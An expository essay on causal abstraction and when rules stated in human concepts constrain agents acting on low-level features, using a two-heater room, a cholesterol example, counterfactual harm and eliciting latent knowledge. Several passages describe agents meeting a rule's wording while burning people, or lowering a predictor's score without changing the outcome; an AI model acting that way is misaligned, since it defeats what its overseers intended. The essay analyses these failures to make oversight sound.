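# When Rules Stated in Human Concepts Can Constrain Agents That Act on Raw Features

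## The problem of rules written in one vocabulary and obeyed in another

People who set rules for AI systems write them in words such as "room temperature", "harm" or "a cheap plan". The systems that have to obey these rules work with pixels, sensor readings, motor currents, or activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. None of these is labeled "harm", so something has to connect the two vocabularies. Until we know what that connection is and how well it works, "the system complied" is ambiguous. It may mean only that the rule was satisfied as worded, or it may mean that what the rule's author wanted did happen.

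The overseer is the person or institution that writes the rule and judges compliance, and the agent is the system that chooses how to act. The low-level state consists of the detailed variables that the agent senses, computes with or changes. The high-level description consists of the values of the overseer's concepts in the same situation. A translation map, τ, is a function that turns each low-level state into a high-level description.

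A map from raw features to human concepts can be trivial to write down. For example, the average of two temperature readings is their sum divided by two. It is harder to establish that the overseer's beliefs about the concepts, especially beliefs about what actions do, stay true once the map ties those concepts to raw features. The main tool for establishing this is causal abstraction, the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one.

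### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and of equations that say how each variable depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill and three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 0 for no and 1 for yes. The gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether there is meat on the grill have no equations. Their values come from outside the model, and an assignment of values to all four is a context. With the gas connected, the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a high flame and well-done meat.

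An intervention sets a variable from outside and lets the rest follow. It is represented by replacing the equation for that variable with the imposed value and solving again. In the context above, forcing the flame to low makes the meat come out rare but leaves the gas level at 3, because the change runs from cause to effect and not back. Setting a value is therefore different from seeing it. Someone who sees a low flame on an untouched grill can infer that the knob is at low, while someone who forced the flame down can infer nothing about the knob.

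The equations also depend on things they omit. A grill needs oxygen, for example, but the model has no variable for it, so the equations hold only when there is enough.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, also give each model a set of allowed interventions. They need this set because some low-level interventions change only part of what a high-level variable summarises, and so have no counterpart in the high-level model. Their example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. The low-level model contains wind speeds and sea-surface temperatures at many grid points, while the high-level model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern. For the high-level model to count as causal, setting the wind pattern must have a definite effect on the temperature pattern, whichever detailed winds produce that wind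 pattern. The room in the next example does not meet this requirement.

### The two-heater room

The left half of a room has temperature L and the right half has temperature R, each between 5 and 45 degrees Celsius. The overseer thinks in terms of one quantity, "room temperature", which is the average M = (L + R)/2. The overseer also cares about the temperature of the hottest spot, P = max(L, R), because that is what burns people, but assumes that P equals M.

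There are two causal models of the room. In the overseer's model, P depends on M through the equation P = M, while in the detailed model, P depends on L and R through P = max(L, R). The translation map from the detailed model to the overseer's averages L and R to get M and leaves P unchanged.

Now the overseer writes a rule: keep room temperature at 25 degrees or below. The agent controls a heater in each half. Here are four ways for it to bring M to exactly 25:

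| L | R | M | P, by the overseer's model | P, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 35 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 45 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 45 |

Each row is an implementation of the same high-level act, "set room temperature to 25". In the last row, the agent accurately reports M = 25, but someone resting against the left wall gets burned. An agent with no ill will could still choose this implementation for any task that goes faster with one side of the room hot, such as drying laundry.

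The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them, so the overseer's equation is off by P − M = |L − R|/2. This error is zero when the halves match and reaches 20 degrees when they differ as much as the heaters allow.

An obvious repair is to write the rule about P and put a thermometer on each side of the room. This works here because the example has only two low-level numbers and the reader already knows which fact about them matters. The overseer of a real agent faces millions of variables and has to know in advance which of the details that the concept averages away can hurt someone.

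### Why sorting states correctly is not enough

A rule applied to a classifier's output can fail even when the classifier correctly tells from raw inputs whether the room is "at 25 degrees" or whether a scene contains "harm". In the room example, a procedure computes M from L and R without error, and the burn still happens because the rule relies on a false claim about an effect, that setting M to 25 leaves the hottest spot at 25.

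Past data may not show that such a claim is false. Suppose that for years the room had a single central heater that warmed both halves equally. Then L = R on every recorded day, and the overseer's equation P = M fits every observation. The equation fails only when an agent with two heaters heats the halves unequally.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, made the distinction precise for images. In their main example, one hidden coin toss decides whether a picture contains a vertical bar, and another decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. A horizontal bar makes some behaviour T more likely in a person or machine that sees the picture. The coin toss that produces a vertical bar also makes T more likely, whether or not anyone looks at that bar. Both bars therefore predict T equally well, but only the horizontal bar causes it. Painting a vertical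 bar into a picture doesn't change how likely T is, because it doesn't change the coin toss.

They then sort all possible images in two ways. The observational partition groups images together if seeing them gives the same probability of T. The causal partition groups them together if *producing* them, with the rest of the world held fixed, gives the same probability of T. They prove in their Causal Coarsening Theorem that, for almost all ways of assigning the probabilities, images that predict T equally also have the same effect on T, but images with the same effect may predict T differently. In the example, distinguishing four kinds of image (neither bar, either one alone, or both) is useful for predicting T, but someone who wants to change T needs to distinguish only two.

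An agent told to keep T rare, and guided by a good predictor of T, can lower the predictor's score by erasing vertical bars without making T any rarer. Chalupka and colleagues give the everyday example of a barometer, which predicts the weather very well even though moving its needle does nothing to the weather. Their theorem means that an experimenter can usually test one image from each predictive class instead of every image. Those experiments are still necessary, because labels alone don't show which changes to an image would change T.

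For a word like "harm", even knowing the effect of every act is not enough. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. No rule about survival rates can distinguish the two treatments, yet half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it.

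Their definition captures this by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to them under a default action, here no treatment, and counting only the losses. Expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. They also prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. That gain is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1), so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

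Computing such a score requires a causal model detailed enough to answer questions about individual cases that nobody can observe twice. The overseer must also choose a default, because the meaning of "harm" doesn't specify one. A snapshot of the ward, no matter how detailed, therefore can't determine the value of "harm" in the rule "do no harm".

### Where the question came from

Researchers tried to bind software agents by such rules before modern machine learning. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined an agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. They proposed a constraint called "dont-disturb", which forbids any step of a plan from making a protected statement false if it was true at the start. Before the planner adds a deletion, it checks each of the deletion's listed effects against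 the constraint. If an effect would violate the constraint, the planner has to archive the file first or drop the deletion.

Weld and Etzioni's approach works within its assumptions. Every action comes with a complete list of the facts it changes, the agent fully knows the initial state, and the rule and the list share one vocabulary of predicates. An agent that acts through pixels and activations has no such list. The main problem is then translating the rule into the agent's terms, which Weld and Etzioni could set aside.

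Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to an agent's goal when the agent replaces the model of the world in which the goal was defined. His example is an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as moving atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms for the goal to refer to. De Blanc proposed looking for a function φ that maps states of the new model to states of the old one, then judging each new state by applying the old goal to its translation. A good φ preserves predictions. If the agent translates a state, predicts the result of an action in the other model, and translates that result back, the answer should be close to the direct prediction.

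De Blanc tried this method on a corridor that the agent had modelled as four cells long but that actually had five. The search mapped each end to the matching end and the new middle cell about equally to the two middle cells of the old model, so the goal "stand at the right end" kept its meaning. He called the method ad hoc and said it would not scale to large models, and it has lasted less well than the requirement that translation and prediction agree.

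The difficulty remains even when the human concept is precisely defined. *Ontology identification* describes a programmer who wants an agent to make as much diamond as possible and can define diamond exactly, as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. If the agent predicts its sensor inputs with arbitrary programs, the programmer has no general way to find carbon in those programs. If the programmer instead rewards the agent for pictures of diamonds, the agent will produce pictures rather than diamonds.

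In 2020 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), recast the problem as one of translation. As computing power and information become cheap, he argued, software can predict the physical world in ever finer detail, and the main limit becomes our ability to tell it what we want. A detailed physical model has no built-in concept of "tree" or "cat". Better programming tools, training on examples and rewards for good results all reduce how much people must translate by hand. But in his view each still depends on getting an initial translation right, because "learn what I mean by this" is itself an instruction in human terms.

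The writer of a newsletter on alignment research objected that one could start with slow, reversible actions, see what goes wrong, and improve. That might remove 95% of the problems, and the improved system could help with the rest. Wentworth answered that the dangerous errors are among the remaining cases, which are too rare for trials to catch, and that having 95% of a dictionary's entries right does not help anyone find the wrong ones. They agreed that this was the central point of their disagreement. The two-heater room suggests that trial and error corrects the overseer only if somebody checks the outcome without relying on the concept that failed, for instance by feeling the left wall rather than reading M again.

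*The Pointers Problem*, a companion essay by Wentworth, adds that some concepts refer to nothing real. People care about things they infer and never observe directly, and the inference can be mistaken. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. The overseer of the room has a smaller problem, because "room temperature" does refer to a real average and only the belief about the hottest spot is false.

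*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) treats the question as a training problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. The human concept "where the diamond is" has values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the AI's model might have an entry for every position (x, y, z), recording what is there. One can translate between them by searching the positions for the diamond and looking up which human value covers that spot. But it is hard to train a system to report the result of this calculation rather than what a person would conclude from the video, because the two give identical answers on every case that people can check.

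Mismatched concepts also distort what an agent learns about people. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without knowing that it is one. An observer who assumes that everybody has the concept "bike lane" will infer that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. In the paper's maze simulations, some demonstrators went to the goal they liked less because they did not know that certain blocks had gaps to walk through. A learner that assumed shared concepts was confident, wrongly, that they preferred that goal, while one that inferred concepts and preferences together got the preference right.

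They also show that the loss is at most γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest mismatch between the real and the assumed consequences of an action, where R is the largest reward and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent weighs the future. The multiplier on R is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so for an agent that plans far ahead, even a small mismatch can lead to a large loss.

How far AI systems' concepts differ from ours is disputed, but correct answers are weak evidence that they match. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports on puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since overtaken, rivalled people in accuracy on the text version, but about 27% of its correct grids rested on a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not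 intended. AI models' written rules referred to cells, rows and columns more often than people's did, and to objects less often.

### Where the connection can break

A rule stated in the overseer's concepts can fail to constrain an agent in several ways. The overseer's equations can fail to match the translated outcome of an act available to the agent, as P = M does, and even a small mismatch can exceed the margin the rule leaves. Two acts can fit the same high-level description and affect people differently. A real act, such as heating only the left half, can correspond to no intervention in the overseer's model, or correspond to one only because somebody decided to count it. The classifier or procedure that computes the rule's terms in practice can misread the raw inputs. A search for the overseer's concept inside the agent's network can find a pattern that tracks the concept but plays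 no part in the agent's choices. An agent can also represent the rule's terms correctly but act on something else. Finally, the agent's concepts, or the world, can change after the translation has been checked.

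## Exact causal abstraction and the conditions for meaningful compliance

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when the connection between two levels holds, which we need to know before we can say when it breaks. The paper motivates its definition with blood cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol led to less heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. No equation from total cholesterol to heart disease can be correct for both diets, just as no equation from room temperature to the hottest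 spot can be correct for every way of heating the room.

### Exact transformations

The definition compares two causal models. Each comes with a set of allowed interventions and with probabilities for its contexts. The translation map τ connects their states, and an intervention map, ω, turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed intervention i:

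distribution of τ(low-level outcome of i) = distribution of high-level outcome of ω(i)

The commuting condition holds when acting and then translating gives the same result as translating and then acting. When it holds for a gas, an engineer can predict how heating will change its temperature and pressure without calculating how every molecule moves and then averaging.

ω must meet two further requirements. It must map at least one low-level intervention to each high-level intervention, so that every act in the high-level model can be carried out. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one low-level act consists of another plus an extra step, the high-level counterpart of the longer act cannot contradict that of the shorter one. Suppose that Y is the sum of X₁ and X₂, and that X₁ is 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes Y equal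 0. If ω maps these acts to "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", the agent's second act extends its first, but in the overseer's model the second act contradicts the first.

Whether an abstraction is exact depends on the set of allowed interventions. In one example from Rubenstein and colleagues, two bulbs light a room that also has a window. People cannot reach the switch and there are no curtains, so the allowed interventions are to remove either bulb, both or neither. Each exactness proof in their paper holds for a stated set of interventions, and they warn that larger sets would break the exactness.

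One of those proofs shows that a model of the averages is exact for acts that set all the low-level causes together, provided that effects are linear and every cause has the same total effect. Suppose the overseer of the two-heater room cares about heat lost to the outdoors and not about the hottest spot. Each half loses k units of heat for every degree it is above the outdoor temperature O. The total loss is k(L − O) + k(R − O), which equals 2k(M − O). Room temperature is then a valid cause of heat loss, even when one half is at 45 degrees and the other at 5. It stops being valid if the left wall is thinner, so that k differs between the halves. "Room temperature" can therefore be certified as a sound concept only for a given effect and a given set of acts, not in general.

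Exact transformations also chain together. If a model of objects is exact for a model of pixels, and a model of harms is exact for the model of objects, then the model of harms is exact for the model of pixels. An engineer can therefore check the two links separately.

### What the first definition let through

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, found that exact transformations can link unrelated models. For example, one model might describe a room that is certain to stay at 18 degrees, and another a bank account that is certain to stay at 500 dollars. If the only allowed intervention in each is to do nothing, and τ maps every state of the room to "500 dollars", then the account model is an exact transformation of the room model. The reverse works too. The commuting condition rules out almost nothing when few interventions are allowed and few contexts have positive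 probability.

Their repair is to demand a match for every probability distribution over the low-level contexts. They prove that this is the same as having a context map, τ_U, that pairs each low-level context u with a high-level one so that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. Here M_L(u, i) is the state that the low-level model produces in context u after i, and M_H works likewise for the high level. The two levels now have to agree case by case, where before they only had to agree in their statistics. The criticism has less force in frameworks such as *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), which takes probabilities as basic instead of deriving them from equations. But an overseer has a practical reason to want the stricter version. A new agent changes which situations are common, and a match that relied on the old frequencies may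 not survive.

A second gap is that ω can be chosen freely. In one house, a switch controls a lamp, and people may set only the switch. In another, no wire connects the two, and people may only set both on or both off. Let τ leave every value unchanged, and let ω pair "turn the switch off" in the first house with "set switch and lamp off by hand" in the second, and likewise for "on". Each model then counts as a transformation of the other under every permitted intervention. An overseer who believes that the switch controls the lamp would count as right about the unwired house, but only because someone chose to treat setting both by hand as flipping the switch.

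Beckers and Halpern therefore take away the choice and derive ω from τ:

1. List every low-level state in which the variables that the act sets have their imposed values, whatever the values of the other variables.
2. Translate the whole list with τ.
3. If the result is exactly the set of descriptions in which certain concepts have certain values and all other concepts vary freely, the act's counterpart is to give those concepts those values. If no high-level intervention fits, the act has no counterpart.

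They also require τ to reach every high-level state. Otherwise the high-level model could include a variable that τ always maps to "on" and make arbitrary claims about what happens when it is off. A high-level model is a τ-abstraction if it meets these requirements, its context map reaches every high-level context, and its interventions are the counterparts of the allowed interventions. This is the sense of "exact abstraction" that is useful for judging compliance.

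### Constructive abstraction and the variables it leaves out

Usually each concept has its own group of low-level variables, and an abstraction with this structure is called constructive. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give the example of a study of restaurant meals and body mass index. Carbohydrate, fat and protein form one group, which determines the concept "calories" as 4 times the grams of carbohydrate plus 9 times the grams of fat plus 4 times the grams of protein. The dish and the body mass index each form a group with a single variable. The restaurant belongs to no group, so it is unmapped.

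Requiring each concept to depend on a separate group of raw features rules out concepts that overlap. Beckers and Halpern consider a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, with one concept that counts black pixels in the upper half and another that counts them in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. An order to make the upper half all black and the left half all white therefore cannot be carried out, although either part could be carried out alone.

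Whether an abstraction is constructive also depends on how the low-level state is encoded. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start with two binary features, each its own concept. They replace the first feature with a number that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This loses no information, and the levels still agree on every intervention. But setting the first concept to 0 now means copying the second number into the first, which doesn't set either number to a fixed value. They prove that the only re-codings guaranteed to keep every constructive abstraction on given groups of features are those that re-code each group separately and then, at most, reorder the coordinates.

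Definitions differ on how they treat acts on unmapped variables. The strict form of Beckers and Halpern's definition requires agreement on every low-level intervention that has a counterpart. An act on an unmapped variable alone leaves every description possible, so by the recipe above its counterpart is "do nothing", and agreement means that the act changes none of the overseer's concepts. The version used by Zaghw and colleagues covers only acts that set whole groups of variables belonging to concepts, so it excludes acts on unmapped variables. The strict form protects an overseer more, because it rules out an agent changing a concept through a variable the overseer never thought about. Some tests also cover such acts. For example, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds a dummy variable to the high-level model so that its samples can include interventions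 on unmapped variables.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can drop a variable without loss if no allowed intervention sets it and the model has no causal loops. A building engineer who leaves the fan out of a heating model relies on this result, but the proof no longer applies once an agent can switch the fan off.

### The room, worked through

In the two-heater room, the group {L, R} determines M, and P translates to itself.

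The low-level states that fit the act "set L to 45 and R to 5" have those two temperatures and any value of P. They translate to M = 25 with any value of P, so the act's high-level counterpart is "set M to 25". Acting and then translating gives M = 25 and P = 45, while translating and then acting gives M = 25 and P = 25. Because these results differ, the model P = M is not exact if this act is allowed.

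Adding a fan that mixes the air so well that L and R are always equal, whether or not anyone is heating the room, makes P = M exact. Every act on the temperatures now sets both halves to some common value t. Acting and then translating gives M = t and P = max(t, t) = t. Translating and then acting gives M = t and P = M = t, which is the same result for every t. The fan has only narrowed the range of possible situations and acts, leaving the concepts and the overseer's equation unchanged. People rely on such limits without noticing. Beckers and colleagues remark that nobody who sets a room to 70°F considers superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and that a heater with a fan makes that outcome unlikely anyway. Even with the fan, the room doesn't meet the strict form of constructive abstraction, which requires agreement on "L = 45, R = 5" whether or not anyone could bring it about.

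Setting L alone matches no high-level intervention. If L is set to 30 and R can be anything from 5 to 45, M can be anything from 17.5 to 37.5, which is neither a single value nor the full range. An agent with a heater only in the left half changes both M and P, but no claim that the overseer's model is exact covers anything the agent does.

This result depends on the temperatures having limits. If L and R could be any number, setting L to 30 would still leave every value of M possible, so under the recipe the act's counterpart would be "do nothing". Beckers and Halpern find the same oddity when they describe a falling object by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the object's mass leaves every pair of energies possible (given the right speed and height), so the counterpart is "do nothing", even though changing the mass changes both energies. They remove such acts from the allowed set.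 That is a reasonable fix for a modeller, but an overseer can't remove an agent's options by leaving them out of a definition.

The gap also appears outside physics. In another of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups. In the high-level model, advertisements affect each group's vote total, and the totals determine the winner. An overseer could use that model to write rules about which advertisements a campaign agent may run. But the model has no clear counterpart to changing voter 3's vote, so it doesn't help the overseer write rules for an agent that can bribe individual voters.

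### When compliance carries the intended meaning

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which notion of abstraction fits which situation. For rules, one can choose a notion by working backwards from what the overseer wants. The result below follows quickly from the definitions and is not a theorem from any of these papers.

Suppose that the overseer, shown everything about a low-level state, would accept some states and reject others. The rule permits a set of descriptions, and each permitted description fits at least one state that the overseer accepts. (If not, the rule is simply badly drafted.) To judge an act, the overseer reads the situation and the act in the rule's terms, feeds both into the high-level model, and checks whether the predicted description is a permitted one. If it is, the act complies. Compliance guarantees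 an acceptable outcome if three conditions hold:

1. No two low-level states share a description while the overseer accepts only one of them.
2. Every act open to the agent is an allowed intervention, and the two levels agree on its outcome.
3. The labelling function, the procedure that computes the rule's terms from raw inputs, reads the situation and the act correctly.

To prove this, suppose that act i complies in context u, so the overseer predicts some permitted description h. By condition 3, the overseer starts from the right situation and the right act, so h = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)). By condition 2, h is also the translation of M_L(u, i), the state that results. Because the rule permits h, at least one acceptable state has that description. By condition 1, every state with that description is then acceptable, including the one that results.

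The room example shows that dropping any one condition removes the guarantee. Suppose the overseer accepts a state only if the hottest spot is at most 30 degrees and the air is safe to breathe, while the rule permits any description with P at most 30.

Only condition 1 fails if the fan keeps running and the agent can choose between an electric heater and a charcoal burner. Both bring the whole room to 25 degrees. The thermometer is accurate, and the levels agree exactly because carbon monoxide has no effect on any temperature. But the burner's carbon monoxide poisons people, and no concept in the rule depends on it, so exact agreement between the levels doesn't protect them. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can drop any variable that affects nothing else in the model, since the remaining variables behave as before. The causal theory therefore lets a modeller discard a side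 effect that matters only in itself.

Only condition 2 fails if the heaters are clean electric ones and the fan is off. The agent sets L to 45 and R to 5, and the overseer correctly reads M = 25 and predicts P = 25, but the left wall reaches 45 degrees. Condition 1 holds because acceptability still depends only on P, which is part of the description.

Only condition 3 fails if the fan is turned back on and the thermometer hangs in a draught, where it reads 10 degrees low. The agent heats the whole room to 35 degrees, but the overseer reads 25 and predicts that the hottest spot will be 25, so the act passes.

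The conditions are sufficient but stronger than they need to be. The proof would still work if the overseer's model erred on the side of caution, for instance by always overestimating the temperature of the hottest spot. If the levels agree only to within some bounded error, a rule needs a margin large enough to cover that error. Condition 2 also assumes it is clear which modelled intervention a real act corresponds to. That is a substantial assumption, because *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a τ-abstraction that turns a model with correct predictions about real acts into one with incorrect predictions.

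Condition 1, which concerns what the overseer would accept, is easy to confuse with the abstract invariance condition discussed in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025). Abstract invariance requires that states with the same description have the same later effects, and it is part of what makes condition 2 possible. The charcoal burner satisfies abstract invariance but fails condition 1.

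Agreement between levels can also be misleading. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (2026) gives an example in which the high-level model is right about every high-level intervention but is still not a faithful picture of the system, because a low-level variable's influences on a concept cancel out. In the room, a device that warms the left half exactly as much as it cools the right would seem to do nothing if we looked only at M. The paper assumes that such cancellations do not occur. That assumption is natural for weather or biology, where an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but it is much less safe for an agent that chooses its acts and does better when M does not change.

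Condition 2 is the most likely of the three to fail as the agent gains abilities, because it covers *every act open to the agent*. Giving an agent a second heater or access to the fan switch can make a sound rule unsound, even if the rule, the sensors and the room stay the same. The overseer can respond by removing acts, such as by locking the fan switch, or by adding concepts until the levels agree on the new acts too. Removing acts takes less work when there are few of them and the overseer knows them all.

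### Rules about states, effects and blame

So far the overseer has judged acts by their predicted effects. Other rules need less from the two levels, or more.

| Rule | Question it raises | What the levels must agree on |
|---|---|---|
| The hottest spot must stay at or below 30 degrees. | What is the case? | Observations |
| Do nothing that would take the hottest spot above 30. | What would this act do? | Interventions |
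| Do not burn anyone who would otherwise have been fine. | What would have happened otherwise? | Counterfactuals |

The right-hand column follows Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions, which *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) summarises as observing, acting and imagining. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it. For example, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes observing as the special case of intervening on nothing. But Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for almost all causal models, observations leave questions about interventions and counterfactuals open. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this theorem.

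A rule about states is the easiest to enforce. If the overseer measures every concept in the rule after the act, the high-level equations are not needed, and conditions 1 and 3 are enough. Often, though, the overseer measures one concept and infers another, such as reading M and assuming P. That inference is reliable only if the same combinations of values occur at both levels *while the agent is running the heaters*. Records from the years of central heating cannot show whether they do, because the new data come from the agent's actions.

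A high-level model can match every observation and still mispredict the effects of an action, so an agent that relies on it can break a rule about effects. Xia and Bareinboim give the example of a cancer drug that comes in two doses. Half the patients are rich, and rich patients are more likely to take both doses. The drug works only for them. A researcher simplifies the data to two concepts, "completed treatment" and "recovered", and leaves out wealth. The high-level model matches every observed frequency, including a recovery rate of about 85% among those who completed treatment. But if a hospital made everyone take both doses, only 50% would recover (90% of the rich and 10% of the poor), while the model still predicts 85%. An agent using this model and told to "give the treatment only if at least 80% will recover" would treat everyone, breaking the rule even though its model fits all the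 data.

Rules about blame concern past events. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes questions about interventions as typically prospective and counterfactual questions as typically retrospective. A trial can address "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?", but "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?", an example in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), concerns one headache that is already over. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) describes counterfactuals as the building blocks of legal and moral reasoning.

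The two treatments that Richens, Beard and Thompson compared show why agreement on the effects of interventions is not enough to assign blame. Suppose a hospital uses treatment 2, which kills some patients, while the overseer's model describes treatment 1, which has the same survival rate but kills nobody. The model gives the correct survival rate after every intervention. But it implies that none of the patients who died under treatment would have lived without it, when in fact half would have. The survival rates alone are compatible with any share from none to all of those patients.

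The hospital's model and the overseer's model are exact transformations of each other, because Rubenstein's condition compares only the distribution of outcomes after each intervention. (Rubenstein and colleagues say they do not treat counterfactual reasoning.) But neither model is a τ-abstraction of the other. The hospital's model includes patients who would live untreated and die treated, and the overseer's model has no such patients for the context map to pair them with. A τ-abstraction must agree in every context, so it gives the right answer about what would have happened in the same case under any other allowed intervention. An overseer who compares an act with a default can therefore rely on a τ-abstraction if the default is also an allowed intervention and condition 1 holds for pairs of outcomes.

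*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's view that the hierarchy does not justify treating interventions and counterfactuals as separate levels. He has a point about many everyday "what if" questions, which an experiment can answer. But the distinction matters for rules, because a rule against killing patients who would have lived forbids only one of the two treatments.

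Even agreement on counterfactuals may not cover everything people mean by blame. Formal accounts of actual causation define the cause of an outcome relative to a causal model and a context, so the same burn may have different causes in a coarse model and a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern leave open how to apply such accounts across two models, for instance when an event in the low-level model causes one in the high-level model. An overseer who writes "do not be the cause of harm" therefore also has to specify which model to use to identify the cause.

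## Approximate abstraction and how much margin a rule needs

Exact agreement between two levels is rare. The high-level El Niño model that Chalupka and colleagues learned from climate data in 2016 predicted sea temperatures only approximately, and Beckers and colleagues think high-level models in science are generally approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is slightly inaccurate for every real gas, but engineers still use it. A rule based on an approximate model can still work if the overseer knows how large the model's error can get and leaves at least that much margin before the limit.

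### Measuring the error

The definition of Beckers and colleagues starts from a distance d between high-level descriptions, such as the difference in degrees between two temperatures. The distance between a low-level model M_L and a high-level model M_H is then

d_τ(M_L, M_H) = min over τ_U, max over i and u, of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

where i runs over the allowed interventions, u over the low-level contexts, and τ_U over the context maps that reach every high-level context. For El Niño, the calculation goes like this:

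1. Choose a detailed wind pattern and a context, meaning the outside influences on wind and sea.
2. Impose those winds in the detailed model, compute the sea temperature at every grid point, and summarise the result as one high-level temperature pattern.
3. Summarise the winds and the context first, and let the high-level model predict the temperature pattern.
4. Record the distance between the two answers.
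5. Repeat for every allowed wind pattern and every context, and keep the largest distance.
6. Try every way of matching contexts between the levels, and keep the matching that makes this largest distance smallest.

If the result is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. The error is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact.

Other measures count mistakes. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables whose connecting arrow differs between two causal graphs. The structural intervention distance counts the pairs for which setting one variable has a different effect on the other in the two models. A model of the room that is wrong by 1 degree and one that is wrong by 20 can score the same on both, so an overseer can't use either count to decide how far to stay from a limit.

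### The margin result

Suppose the error is at most α and the rule forbids certain descriptions. If the predicted description is more than α away from every forbidden one, the translated outcome obeys the rule.

To prove this, let h be the prediction for an act in some context, and let a be the translated outcome. By the definition of d_τ, a lies at most α from h. Every forbidden description lies more than α from h, so a is not forbidden.

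In the two-heater room, suppose a weak fan keeps the halves within 2 degrees of each other. The overseer's equation P = M is off by |L − R|/2, so α = 1, and "no spot above 30" is safe whenever the model predicts 29 or less. A prediction of 29.5 is not safe, because the halves could be at 30.5 and 28.5. Stronger and weaker fans give other margins:

| Largest gap between the halves | α | Highest safe prediction |
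|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 29 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 40 (no fan) | 20 | 10 |

Without a fan, the overseer would have to keep the room at 10 degrees, which defeats the purpose of heating it.

Some of that margin is unnecessary, because a single α applies the worst error anywhere to every prediction, and here the worst error occurs at M = 25. When the average is 10, no spot can be hotter than 15, because the colder half is at least 5. In general the hottest spot is at most 2M − 5, so every average up to 17.5 is safe. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a version of this idea in control theory, constructing simplified models whose permitted error varies with the state.

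Better equations can't always remove the error. At M = 25 without a fan, P can be anything from 25 to 45, so every equation that predicts P from M alone is off by at least 10 degrees in the worst case. Sometimes the problem is the choice of concepts. In one example from Beckers and colleagues, X₁ drives X₂ and X₂ drives X₃, while the high-level model has one concept for X₁ and X₃ together and another for X₂. Setting the first concept changes the second through X₁, and setting the second changes the first through X₃, so each concept would have to cause the other. No set of equations without loops can express that. The overseer then has to change the concepts or restrict the acts.

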